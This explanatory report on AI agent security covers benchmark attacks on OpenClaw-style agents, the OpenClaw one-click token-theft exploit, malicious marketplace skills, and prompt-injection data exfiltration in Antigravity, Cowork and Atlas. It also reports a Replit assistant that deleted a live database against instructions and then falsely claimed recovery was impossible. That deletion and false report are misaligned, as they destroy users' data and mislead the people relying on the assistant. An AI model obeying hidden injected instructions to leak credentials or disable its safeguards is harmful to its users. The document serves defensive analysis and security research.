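The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw with outside restrictions. Those restrictions stopped five attacks, including attempts to steal credentials and to rewrite the agent's own code. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks in its category, but it is off by default, and the researchers turned it on because the project's documentation recommends it. None of the agents could stop a user from extracting a secret another user had told it, or from making it send messages to strangers.

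The main tests used an open model from the Qwen family. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues emphasise that many attacks work whichever model the agent uses, and they did not rework most of the failed attacks, although a real attacker would. Still, the large drop on OpenClaw suggests that a more cautious model can make up for some of the missing controls, at least against attacks that nobody has adapted to it. The table is also a poor guide to which agent is safest, because OpenClaw and IronClaw had almost the same results when they used the stronger model.

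Each of the four agents had some of the standard protections from operating systems, but none had all of them. Pirch and colleagues conclude that a developer could make a more secure agent without new research by combining the protections these four already have.

### Advisories and incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for ranking software risks. Its 2026 survey covered 53 agent projects, 28 of them programming agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Seven projects released new versions at least once a day, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A customer who wants to review each version before installing it can't keep up with that pace, though frequent releases also let developers ship fixes quickly.

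The survey also counted security advisories, the notices projects use to tell users about a flaw. The workflow platform n8n had the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11.

These numbers are a poor guide to which agents are least secure, because an advisory exists only if someone looked for a flaw, found it and reported it, and the project then chose to publish it. Popular projects attract more researchers, and a project that repairs its flaws quietly can have no advisories at all. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of their 30 agents had a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people who report flaws) or another formal way to report them. Developers without a formal reporting channel probably hear about fewer flaws. Claude Code, second on OWASP's list, is also one of the four agents with its own system card. The count alone isn't enough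 to tell whether its 22 advisories reflect weak code, a developer that is open about flaws, or a great deal of attention.

In the programming tool Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that a harmless command on the approved list ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran approved commands without asking the user. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's output could change the boundary of its sandbox. Both products had the right kind of control, as the GitHub assistant did with its command filter, but all three controls were flawed. Codex is also among the few agents with a system card, so good documentation doesn't guarantee security either.

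In August 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten greatest risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, but for this one the project also collected incident records from public databases. The security firm ReversingLabs reported that there were 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents had a weight of one quarter in the ranking, and practitioners' votes made up the rest. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third.

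Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's ranking only because of the votes. On incidents alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to stop it, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may be true, but there would also be few cases if attackers seldom used the technique, or if victims seldom noticed it, like Dana, whose summary mentioned only the parking. The incident records can't settle which explanation is right. Another reason for caution is that Steve Wilson, who co-led the ranking, is also an executive at a company that sells security products, as *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

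Some of the worst recorded failures didn't involve prompt injection. In March 2026 attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. The compromised version was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. In 2025 a programming assistant from Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then falsely reported that the data could not be restored. No attacker was involved, but one who hijacked the assistant could have used the same permission to delete the database.

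### Protections that the large developers document

The largest developers have done considerably more to secure their agents than one might infer from these failures. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief gives examples of current practice covering the model, the code around it and the tools it can use.

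OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over those in outside content. It also stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which blocks one way of leaking data. Google trains Gemini to resist indirect prompt injection, runs classifiers that look for attacks, and advises limiting an agent's actions and resources to those it needs. Microsoft offers developers a filter called Prompt Shields through its Azure cloud service. Anthropic lets users choose which connected tools Claude may use for a task and grant one-time access to sensitive information. It also keeps a directory of vetted tools, although users can add others.

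These protections include several of the controls that IBM's testers found missing elsewhere. The companies behind them are better placed than most to improve an agent because they control both the model and the product. Their agents have also had more documented outside scrutiny. Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing documented for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

The brief also makes a reasonable case for leaving some controls loose. One proposal is to grant a permission only when a task needs it and withdraw it straight afterwards. A user who wants her calendar updated from her mailbox every day would then have to grant the same access each time. The Forum argues that deployers should weigh such inconvenience against the risk, and that technically skilled users may be able to manage more risk than others.

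It openly acknowledges weaknesses in its members' methods. It advises developers not to rely on detecting prompt injections, and to set limits outside the model that no text can override. It warns that permission controls depend on how well each developer implements them, and that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" if users click through them without reading. The GitHub assistant's team had treated a single tag as consent to everything that followed.

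The brief mostly attributes its practices to "some developers", without stating how many use each one or which products enable it by default. The Forum notes that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks, so a customer may have no common score for comparing two agents that both come with an injection filter.

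## What went wrong with OpenClaw?

OpenClaw, the assistant vulnerable to all 16 of Pirch and colleagues' attacks, is free software that people run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025 and called it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that week.

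Owners give OpenClaw orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A program on the owner's machine, the gateway, passes each message to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. These can include running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), changing files, and controlling a web browser.

Silas Cutler of Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of installations Censys could see grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. By 15 February, according to Willison (2026), 600 people had contributed to the code and the project had 196,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub. Steinberger had warned early on that "most non-techies should not install this", according to Enterprise Security Tech.

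### What a new installation could do

OpenClaw usually ran with all the privileges of the person who installed it, and its main session ran outside any sandbox by default. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, warned that without a sandbox an attack could damage basically the entire system. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reported that the software stored passwords and keys as plain text, and that backup files could still hold keys the owner had deleted. OpenClaw did have one important protection on by default. It asked the owner before running commands it classed as dangerous.

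Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw accepted connections from other machines by default. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, published on 9 February, states that OpenClaw "out of the box" accepted connections from any network, including the public internet. The project's own documents contradict this for an ordinary installation. An advisory on versions up to 2026.2.9, listed by GitLab, describes the gateway as accepting connections only from the same machine by default. But OpenClaw's Docker guide confirms that the gateway accepted network connections by default when installed in a container, a packaged environment that many people use on servers.

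*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a defence of the project based on its early-February code, found the same two defaults. It also found that the gateway wouldn't start on a network address unless the owner had set a password or token. The developers had tightened that check on 26 January, so earlier versions may have been less strict. SecurityScorecard was therefore right about containers but wrong about the ordinary installation. Many owners exposed the gateway themselves, often by renting a server to reach their assistant from anywhere.

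### The one-click takeover

A local-only gateway did not protect its owner from CVE-2026-25253, a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Owners managed OpenClaw through a web page called the Control UI, which stored an access token that works like a password. The page took the gateway's address from the link used to open the page, then immediately connected to that address and sent the token without checking the address first.

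depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes an attack built on this mistake:

1. The owner visits a malicious website. A script on the site opens the Control UI in the background, with a link that gives the attacker's server as the gateway.
2. The Control UI connects to that server and hands over the token.
3. The attacker can't reach a local-only gateway from outside, but the script is already running in the owner's browser, on the owner's machine. It uses the token to connect to the real gateway. Browsers normally restrict contact between a website and another site's server, but for this type of connection the receiving program has to check where a request came from, and OpenClaw's gateway didn't.
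4. The token carries administrator rights, so the script turns off the approval prompts and moves commands out of the sandbox.
5. The script runs any command the attacker likes.

The attack takes milliseconds and involves no prompt injection. A better-trained model would not have stopped it, because the script sends commands directly to the gateway. The approval prompts and the sandbox worked as designed, but they would not have stopped it either, because anyone with the token could switch them off.

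The developers quickly fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January, but the fix reached only owners who updated. From that version on, the owner has to confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects to it. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and confirmed that it affected local-only installations.

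### How many installations were exposed?

Several security companies counted the OpenClaw installations that anyone could find on the public internet. Bitsight published its count in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) includes a later figure from Censys.

| Counted by | Date in 2026 | Method | Installations |
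|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Searched for control pages with either of the two older names in the title | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Combined long-term scanning with daily probes | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Searched for page titles, then for the icon shown in the browser tab | 24,034 by title, 40,214 by icon |
| Censys, reported by CyberDesserts | 31 March | Counted machines that answered a probe that day | 63,070 |

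SecurityScorecard also ran a public dashboard, updated every 15 minutes, and news reports soon put the total at about 135,000 exposed deployments. Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, said in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that such counts usually fall after the first scan as people install patches. This one rose because new users arrived faster than existing users secured their machines.

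Much of the spread in these figures comes from timing and method. Censys's first search missed pages that already used the name OpenClaw, which made up 22% of the control pages SecurityScorecard identified by title. Bitsight added up everything it saw over 13 days. The difference between 135,000 and 63,070 can't be used to measure the sharp fall after February that CyberDesserts describes, because the two numbers come from different companies with different methods.

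All these totals measure exposure, meaning that a control page or gateway was reachable from the internet. They don't show that a stranger could get in, and most of the pages Censys found still required a token.

SecurityScorecard also estimated how many installations were exploitable. Its first release counted 12,812 through which an attacker could take over the machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. That is 32% of the 40,214, yet the same release called 63% of deployments vulnerable, and a later version of the company's page gave 35.4%. The evidence for outdated software is better. In the title search, 78% of pages still had one of the old names, and the developers had introduced the new name on the day they released the patch. But an old version can't always be attacked directly. To exploit the one-click flaw, for instance,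 an attacker still had to get the owner to visit a malicious page.

The company's most alarming figure, 53,300 installations linked to earlier breaches, is even weaker evidence about OpenClaw. An installation could be counted as linked just because the organisation hosting the machine had appeared in past breach records.

According to depthfirst, most users ran OpenClaw locally, where scans couldn't find it but a malicious website could still use the one-click attack. The exposure counts therefore omit many people who were at risk. They also include many installations that a stranger couldn't enter, and they don't measure how many owners lost data or money.

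### Malicious skills

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, small packages that contain a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. Most people get them from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. A malicious skill can do harm without exploiting a software flaw, because the agent reads the skill's instructions and has the tools to carry them out. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a researcher's demonstration skill, which had a hidden prompt that could run code on the owner's machine. The researcher used weaknesses in the marketplace's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it registered more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

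Criminals were soon doing the same. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. On 1 February, Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*.

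The most detailed study came four days later from Snyk, a company that makes security tools. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,984 skills, covering everything ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. The researchers read hundreds by hand to work out what could go wrong, then built a scanner that combined fixed rules with language models acting as judges. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%.

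Critical issues were suspicious downloads (found in 10.9% of skills), malicious code (5.3%) and hidden instructions (2.6%), and some skills had more than one. Suspicious downloads included files published by unfamiliar GitHub users, which an honest hobbyist's skill could contain, so the 13.4% of skills with a critical issue may include harmless ones. The team confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, but did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available when the study came out.

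Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the scanner's critical-level checks raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills at another marketplace, skills.sh, and that each check caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But the team had found those malicious skills by following up the scanner's warnings, so the test couldn't measure how many others it had missed. Popular skills are also an easy test for false alarms, and most skills on ClawHub were obscure.

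The percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a harmful skill either. The study counted every copy of a skill, whether or not anyone had downloaded it, and one attacker had uploaded more than 40 near-identical skills.

All the confirmed malicious skills contained harmful code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can get an agent to accept code that a person would reject. But a skill with no malicious content can be dangerous too. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in late January, had a skill that told each agent to return every few hours and fetch new instructions from the site. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues pointed out that Moltbook's operator could have used this skill to hijack the site's 1.5 million users. Scanning the skill at installation would not have revealed what the site might send later.

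### Repairs, and what IBM found still open

Steinberger soon announced a partnership with VirusTotal, which, according to OpenClaw, checks every skill published on ClawHub against its threat data and analyses the code. This would catch known malware and many obvious tricks, but attackers adapted. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found a skill that got past both VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner because its author had padded the file until it was too large for them. OpenClaw has since started checking all skills with NVIDIA's analysis tool as well.

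Eykholt and colleagues at IBM, who had tested two commercial agents the year before, reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. They found that the developers took the risks seriously and kept adding defences. Allowlists, which name what the software will accept, controlled who could talk to the agent in group chats and which plugins and tools it could use. Owners could run tools and browsers in a container, and a built-in audit looked for unsafe settings. The project had also advertised formal verification, a mathematical check that software follows its specification, but had withdrawn the files, so the IBM team couldn't tell what the verification covered.

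The most serious weakness they found was that the agent could alter its own protections. The main session still ran outside the sandbox by default, with the owner's privileges, and could reach OpenClaw's own code and settings. In theory, hidden instructions in a web page or a photo could make the agent switch off its security features. On a machine where administrator commands needed no password, an attacker could also change users' passwords and keep control. Eykholt and colleagues argue that this weakness comes from letting an agent act with all its owner's powers, and that a patch like the one for the one-click flaw would not remove it.

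They also found the allowlists hard to use. Rules applied at four levels (the whole installation, an agent, a session and a tool), and the order of precedence was complicated. An owner could write a rule that the audit accepted as valid but that allowed more than intended.

The February analysis that defended OpenClaw counted 59 claims by outside researchers and judged none of them exploitable in the current code. Yet in May all 16 of Pirch and colleagues' attacks worked. This is probably partly because they defined flaws differently. An advisory of 2 July in GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) refers to a "trusted-operator model", under which the project trusts every installed plugin and anyone who has logged in to the gateway, unless they cross a separate security boundary. Many of the May attacks started from a skill the owner had installed or a person the owner had allowed to send messages. But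 some of the failures were plain programming errors. For example, the audit's check for one dangerous command missed it if a line break came before the bracket.

### From weekend project to foundation

By May 2026 researchers had catalogued more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, five of them critical, though its popularity partly explains the number. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, a summary of a talk by Steinberger, reports that he had received over 1,000 AI-generated security reports, most of them worthless, but someone still had to read them to find the valid ones.

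Steinberger has since joined OpenAI. He decided not to build a company around OpenClaw and instead set up a foundation, which OpenAI supports, to keep it independent. OpenClaw kept growing in popularity. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that the project had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 code changes by 26 August.

OpenClaw's current documentation describes stricter network settings. According to *Network exposure*, the gateway requires authentication by default, even for local connections, and won't start on a network address without it. Containers still accept outside connections by default, which *Security* calls a deliberate exception. An agent with access to the messaging tool can still send messages across conversations and services unless the owner restricts it.

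### Hype without a sales target

OpenClaw was free and had no company behind it when it spread, so pressure for revenue can't explain its early defaults. The case better shows what happens when people adopt software faster than its developers secure it. A personal experiment with full access to a developer's laptop puts only that developer at risk. But within about ten weeks, tens of thousands of people were running the same design, and its marketplace had become worth attacking before anyone was scanning what it offered.

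Steinberger has a reasonable defence. He warned people against using it, advised them to keep the gateway local, and fixed the one-click flaw before depthfirst published it. A volunteer can't stop strangers from installing free software, and EU product law has lighter rules for open-source projects developed outside commercial activity. But he and his contributors chose to run the main session outside a sandbox, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw later showed that external restrictions could stop some of the attacks without any change to OpenClaw's code.

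Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that such risks are common to AI agents in general. That is fair for hidden instructions in web pages, which threaten any agent that reads them. But the gateway also failed to check where a connection came from, a mistake that would have been just as serious in software without a language model.

Businesses tried to profit from the excitement. Around the time of AI.com's Super Bowl commercial in February, its founder, who had paid $70 million for the web address, promoted the product as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name at the time.

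## Does commercial pressure lead developers to neglect security?

OpenClaw spread without a company behind it. Many other agents are commercial products, and a common complaint is that their makers rush them to market. The precise claim is that some companies leave out security controls they know about and could afford, because launching sooner or adding features earns them more. An insecure product alone doesn't prove this, because its developers may have missed the flaw, had no reliable way to fix it, or judged correctly that the fix would cost more than the harm it prevented.

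### Who bears the loss

The economic argument comes from Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper he presented in December 2001, he argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His later retrospective, *Security Economics*, notes that people often date the field to that paper.

One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. This wasn't a clean experiment, since countries differ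 in many ways, but the banks offered much the same service under different rules about who paid.

Anderson wrote in *The Threat* that "things break" when Alice guards a system and Bob bears the cost of failure. With Dana's email assistant, the developer is Alice, because it decides what the code checks before a message goes out. If the bank details leak, much of the harm falls on the tenants, who never bought the assistant and may not know it exists. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who makes it.

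A hypothetical example shows how this can lead a company to leave out worthwhile controls. Suppose an agent has a weakness that creates a 10% chance of an attack causing $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Controls that would remove the risk cost $4 million in engineering and in sales lost from delaying the launch. The controls would have an expected net benefit of $6 million for society as a whole.

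The company, however, compares the $4 million with only the part of the harm it would bear itself. If it would bear 20%, through refunds, lost customers and legal claims, it expects to lose $2 million without the controls, so it saves $2 million by shipping without them. In symbols, a company that bears a share *s* of a harm *H* with probability *p* will pay a cost *C* to prevent it when

*s* × *p* × *H* > *C*.

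With these numbers, the two sides are equal when *s* is 40%, so a company will invest only if it expects to bear more than that.

A company's decision to invest in security depends on its estimate of the risk and on customer demand, as well as on how much of the harm it would pay for. If its managers believe the chance of an attack is 3% instead of 10%, they will expect only $3 million in total harm and ship without the controls, even if the company would have to pay for all of it. If secure products attract customers who add more than $2 million in profit, the company will invest even though it bears only 20% of the harm.

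Competition also affects the decision. Suppose $2.5 million of the $4 million is business lost to competitors during the delay. If every competitor had to do the same work, most of that loss would disappear, and the company could avoid an expected $2 million loss for not much more than $1.5 million. Leaving a weakness unfixed isn't always neglect, however, because if the controls cost $12 million, leaving them out would be the right decision for everyone taken together.

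### Why customers may not reward security

Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain why sellers often can't charge more for better security, as they can for better products in many other markets. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

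Suppose two companies sell email assistants, and one of them has spent $4 million on controls. In a demonstration the two products look alike, or the secure one looks worse because it refuses some requests. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a difference they can't see. Anderson and Tyler Moore drew this conclusion about software in general in a later paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They argued that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing for strengthening their code.

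The model fits agents imperfectly. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their cars, while an agent's developer may not know how well its own product resists attack. Buyers also have some information, since a few developers publish system cards and commission outside tests. But Staufer and colleagues found that most developers publish hardly any safety results, so a customer usually has little evidence for comparing agents.

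Anderson also argued that the software market rewards companies for shipping early. A popular program attracts more users and more companies that build add-ons for it, and customers then find it costly to switch, so whoever gets ahead early can end up with most of the market. He thought this explained a habit he summarised as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". People had blamed the habit on Bill Gates's character, but Anderson wrote that it was perfectly rational in such a market.

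A company competing in a new market also needs outside developers to write for its platform, and strict security makes their work harder. Microsoft's Windows NT, an operating system sold to businesses in the 1990s, had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls irrelevant. OpenClaw had a similar problem, because its main session ran by default with all its owner's permissions.

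It is less clear that early entry wins lasting customers for agents. An assistant that has learned a user's habits and connected to her accounts is a nuisance to replace, and add-ons attract users as they did for Windows. But common standards such as the Model Context Protocol let the same tools work with rival agents, which makes switching easier. Still, a company that believes its competitors will take the customers if it waits has a reason to hurry, even if it is wrong.

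### When nothing goes wrong

Managers can also let security slip without deciding to trade it for sales. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later broke Claude Code's auto mode. Rehberger borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, who coined it for organisations that relax their safety rules, suffer no consequences, and come to treat the relaxed rules as normal. Such habits partly explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

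With agents, the process starts when a company lets a model act on untrusted content without a check it would once have required. Usually nothing bad happens, so the team points to the last launch to justify releasing the next product with the same gap, or letting the agent do more before asking a person. Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

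Several launches without a costly attack are weak evidence that a company's products are secure. If each launch carried a 10% chance of such an attack, a company would still get through ten launches without one about 35% of the time. Attackers also change their behaviour once a product has enough users to be worth attacking, so a first year without attacks does little to predict the second. And a company can count only the attacks that someone notices, so it may record a task as a success when an attack went undetected.

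In the earlier calculation, normalisation lowers managers' estimate of the probability of harm. Once that estimate falls below 4%, making them bear more of the harm won't change their decision, because even the full expected harm is less than the $4 million cost.

Rehberger's account is an analogy supported by examples, and nobody has measured how companies' estimates of risk change after launches without incident. Some launches may also pass without incident because the risk is low. A company that monitors its agents closely and finds few attacks, as OpenAI reported in 2025, has useful evidence about how much to spend on security. Willison takes a gloomier view of the lack of disasters, and has long worried that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes serious, public economic harm.

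### What 35 developers at IBM reported

Economic theory can explain why a company might leave out a control, but not what happens inside product teams. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the company Alinia. The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had built agents for users and tried to reduce the risks. The agents handled work such as customer support, computer maintenance and banking.

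Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about the product and rated how relevant various risks were to it. In an interview of about an hour, they ranked five of the relevant risks by how important it was to address them and explained the order. They then chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the controls against each. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and counted how many developers raised each theme.

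| Obstacle | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost of building and maintaining controls | 22 |
| Controls that behave inconsistently | 17 |
| Unclear ownership of the risk | 15 |
| Lack of mature controls | 13 |
| Controls that make the agent perform worse | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Lack of ways to assess the risk | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| No established guidance, because agents are so new | 9 |
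| Hype about agents | 8 |

The clearest support for the claim is that ten developers described competing business priorities and nine described time pressure. One said their team had few engineers and "prioritized other functionalities first". Others put off safeguards because models and products changed faster than they could test and add them. These counts can't be added together because one developer could raise several themes.

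Engineering cost, the most common complaint, is harder to interpret. The economic argument predicts it, because the company pays the cost while others get much of the benefit. But a developer would also find controls expensive in a company that cared only about safety. Complaints about lost performance are ambiguous for the same reason, such as one developer's remark about the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is."

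Unclear ownership can also leave security gaps, without anyone choosing profit over security. One team's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability. The other team didn't consider the vulnerability a priority, so the first team could only look for a workaround. Another developer said that once they had made an agent as reproducible as they could, any remaining problem was "basically the organization's responsibility".

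Hype played a smaller part than the public debate might suggest. The eight developers who raised it said that exaggerated claims made it hard to work out what agents could do and which risks deserved attention, but none gave hype as a reason for leaving out a control.

In the ranking exercise, developers tended to rank a risk lower if it looked easy to fix. This could mean that developers neglect simple, affordable controls, or that they expect their teams to fix easy problems quickly. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the problems were later fixed.

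The study has several limits. All 35 people worked for one company, which had its own AI ethics board and sold mainly to businesses. They described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their products for missing controls. All of them had worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more aware of risks than most developers. The study also covered many topics besides security, including biased decisions, wasted steps and effects on jobs, so a developer who complained of time pressure may not have been talking about security. The number of people who mention an obstacle also doesn't measure how much it matters.

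Other interviews with developers offer similar evidence but do not establish why developers neglect security. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that organisational and daily workflow constraints shaped how AI practitioners handled privacy and security. IBM's penetration testers questioned two development teams and found that both had misjudged what protected their products, but teams can make that mistake without deadline pressure.

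### Launches with known weaknesses

Some companies have released products, for sale or for public testing, with weaknesses that researchers had already reported. In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in agent. It was based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf in May 2025. He found many of the same flaws in Antigravity, as he describes in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

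Instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent read a file of secrets and leak them through a web request or an image URL. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the user. The agent never asked for approval before using tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Rehberger called the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes" and noted that other programming agents, including Google's own Gemini CLI, were more mature.

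*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes another attack, demonstrated by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a web page carried instructions in letters one pixel high. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the file that held the user's cloud credentials, so the model read it from the command line. The agent's browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests, and the agent sent the credentials there. Both controls were ordinary ones, and Google could have closed the gaps in them without solving prompt injection.

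Google listed data theft and code execution through its agent as known issues and said it was working on fixes. A researcher who had reported a leak through images said Google called it intended behaviour. According to a Hacker News comment quoting Google's page, the agent was cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". At that point, protection depended on the model's training, and no code enforced it.

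Google could afford the repairs. It is less certain that the people who approved the launch knew about the flaws, because Rehberger had reported them to Windsurf. He wrote that an outsider couldn't tell why the flaws were in the product, and guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard. If so, the company failed to pass on what others knew, perhaps because it was in a hurry, rather than weighing the risk and accepting it. Google has since fixed flaws in Antigravity. According to CyberScoop, a researcher reported one on 6 January 2026 that defeated the product's Secure Mode, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty.

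Anthropic's case shows more clearly what the company knew. In January 2026, it released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor showed that hidden text in a document could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The sandbox restricted outside connections but allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, so the hidden text told Cowork to upload the largest file there using the attacker's account key. The attacker could then collect the file from that account. The user didn't have to approve anything.

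Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in an earlier Claude product. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor's researchers, who dated the discovery to October 2025 and said that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it. They also objected that Anthropic had made users responsible for keeping sensitive files away from the agent. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that after the demonstration, Anthropic began updating Cowork to restrict file access.

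Anthropic had advertised that it built Cowork in a week and a half, with Claude Code writing all the code, and The Decoder asked whether security had received enough attention in that time. The short schedule is suggestive, but it can't explain why the flaw existed, because according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had about three months to repair it before Cowork appeared. The decision to launch a product with access to people's files before making that repair is more telling. Anthropic could reply that a research preview is meant for finding problems and that users choose which folders to share. Those are reasons for accepting a risk, but whether competition also played a part isn't public.

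A known weakness at launch doesn't always mean that the developer left out a security control, as OpenAI's Atlas browser shows. Fortune reported that soon after Atlas was released in October 2025, several researchers demonstrated that a few words hidden in a Google document could redirect its agent. The browser company Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the browser agent "expands the security threat surface" and says that work on defences began long before launch. The company trained a model to attack the agent. This model tested each attack in a simulation and revised it based on how the agent responded. In one successful attack, an email planted in a user's inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an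 out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked and released the improved version to all users.

A critic can still argue that OpenAI should have waited or given the agent fewer powers. But that is a criticism of selling a product with a risk nobody knows how to remove, not of skipping a control the company could have added.

### Other explanations

Immature techniques explain part of the problem. Thirteen of the IBM developers said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and 17 worried that the available controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves used a language model. One said, "you are introducing another point of failure". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded even after it had trained its models against prompt injection and added classifiers.

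Immature techniques are a poor explanation for missing controls that engineers have used for years. IBM's penetration testers found that limits on outgoing connections were missing, and Antigravity shipped without approval prompts for connected tools. If immature techniques were the only cause, companies would have similar gaps, and those gaps would be in the protections that are hard to build. But agents differ a great deal in basic protections, such as whether they ask before paying for something.

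Inexperience can account for some of those differences. One IBM developer complained that few senior colleagues had built agents, and another found "zero resources available". Google and Anthropic are unlikely to have lacked security expertise as a whole, but a particular product team might have lacked it. Inexperience is also partly tied to commercial pressure, because a company decides how many security specialists to hire and whether a product can launch before they have reviewed it.

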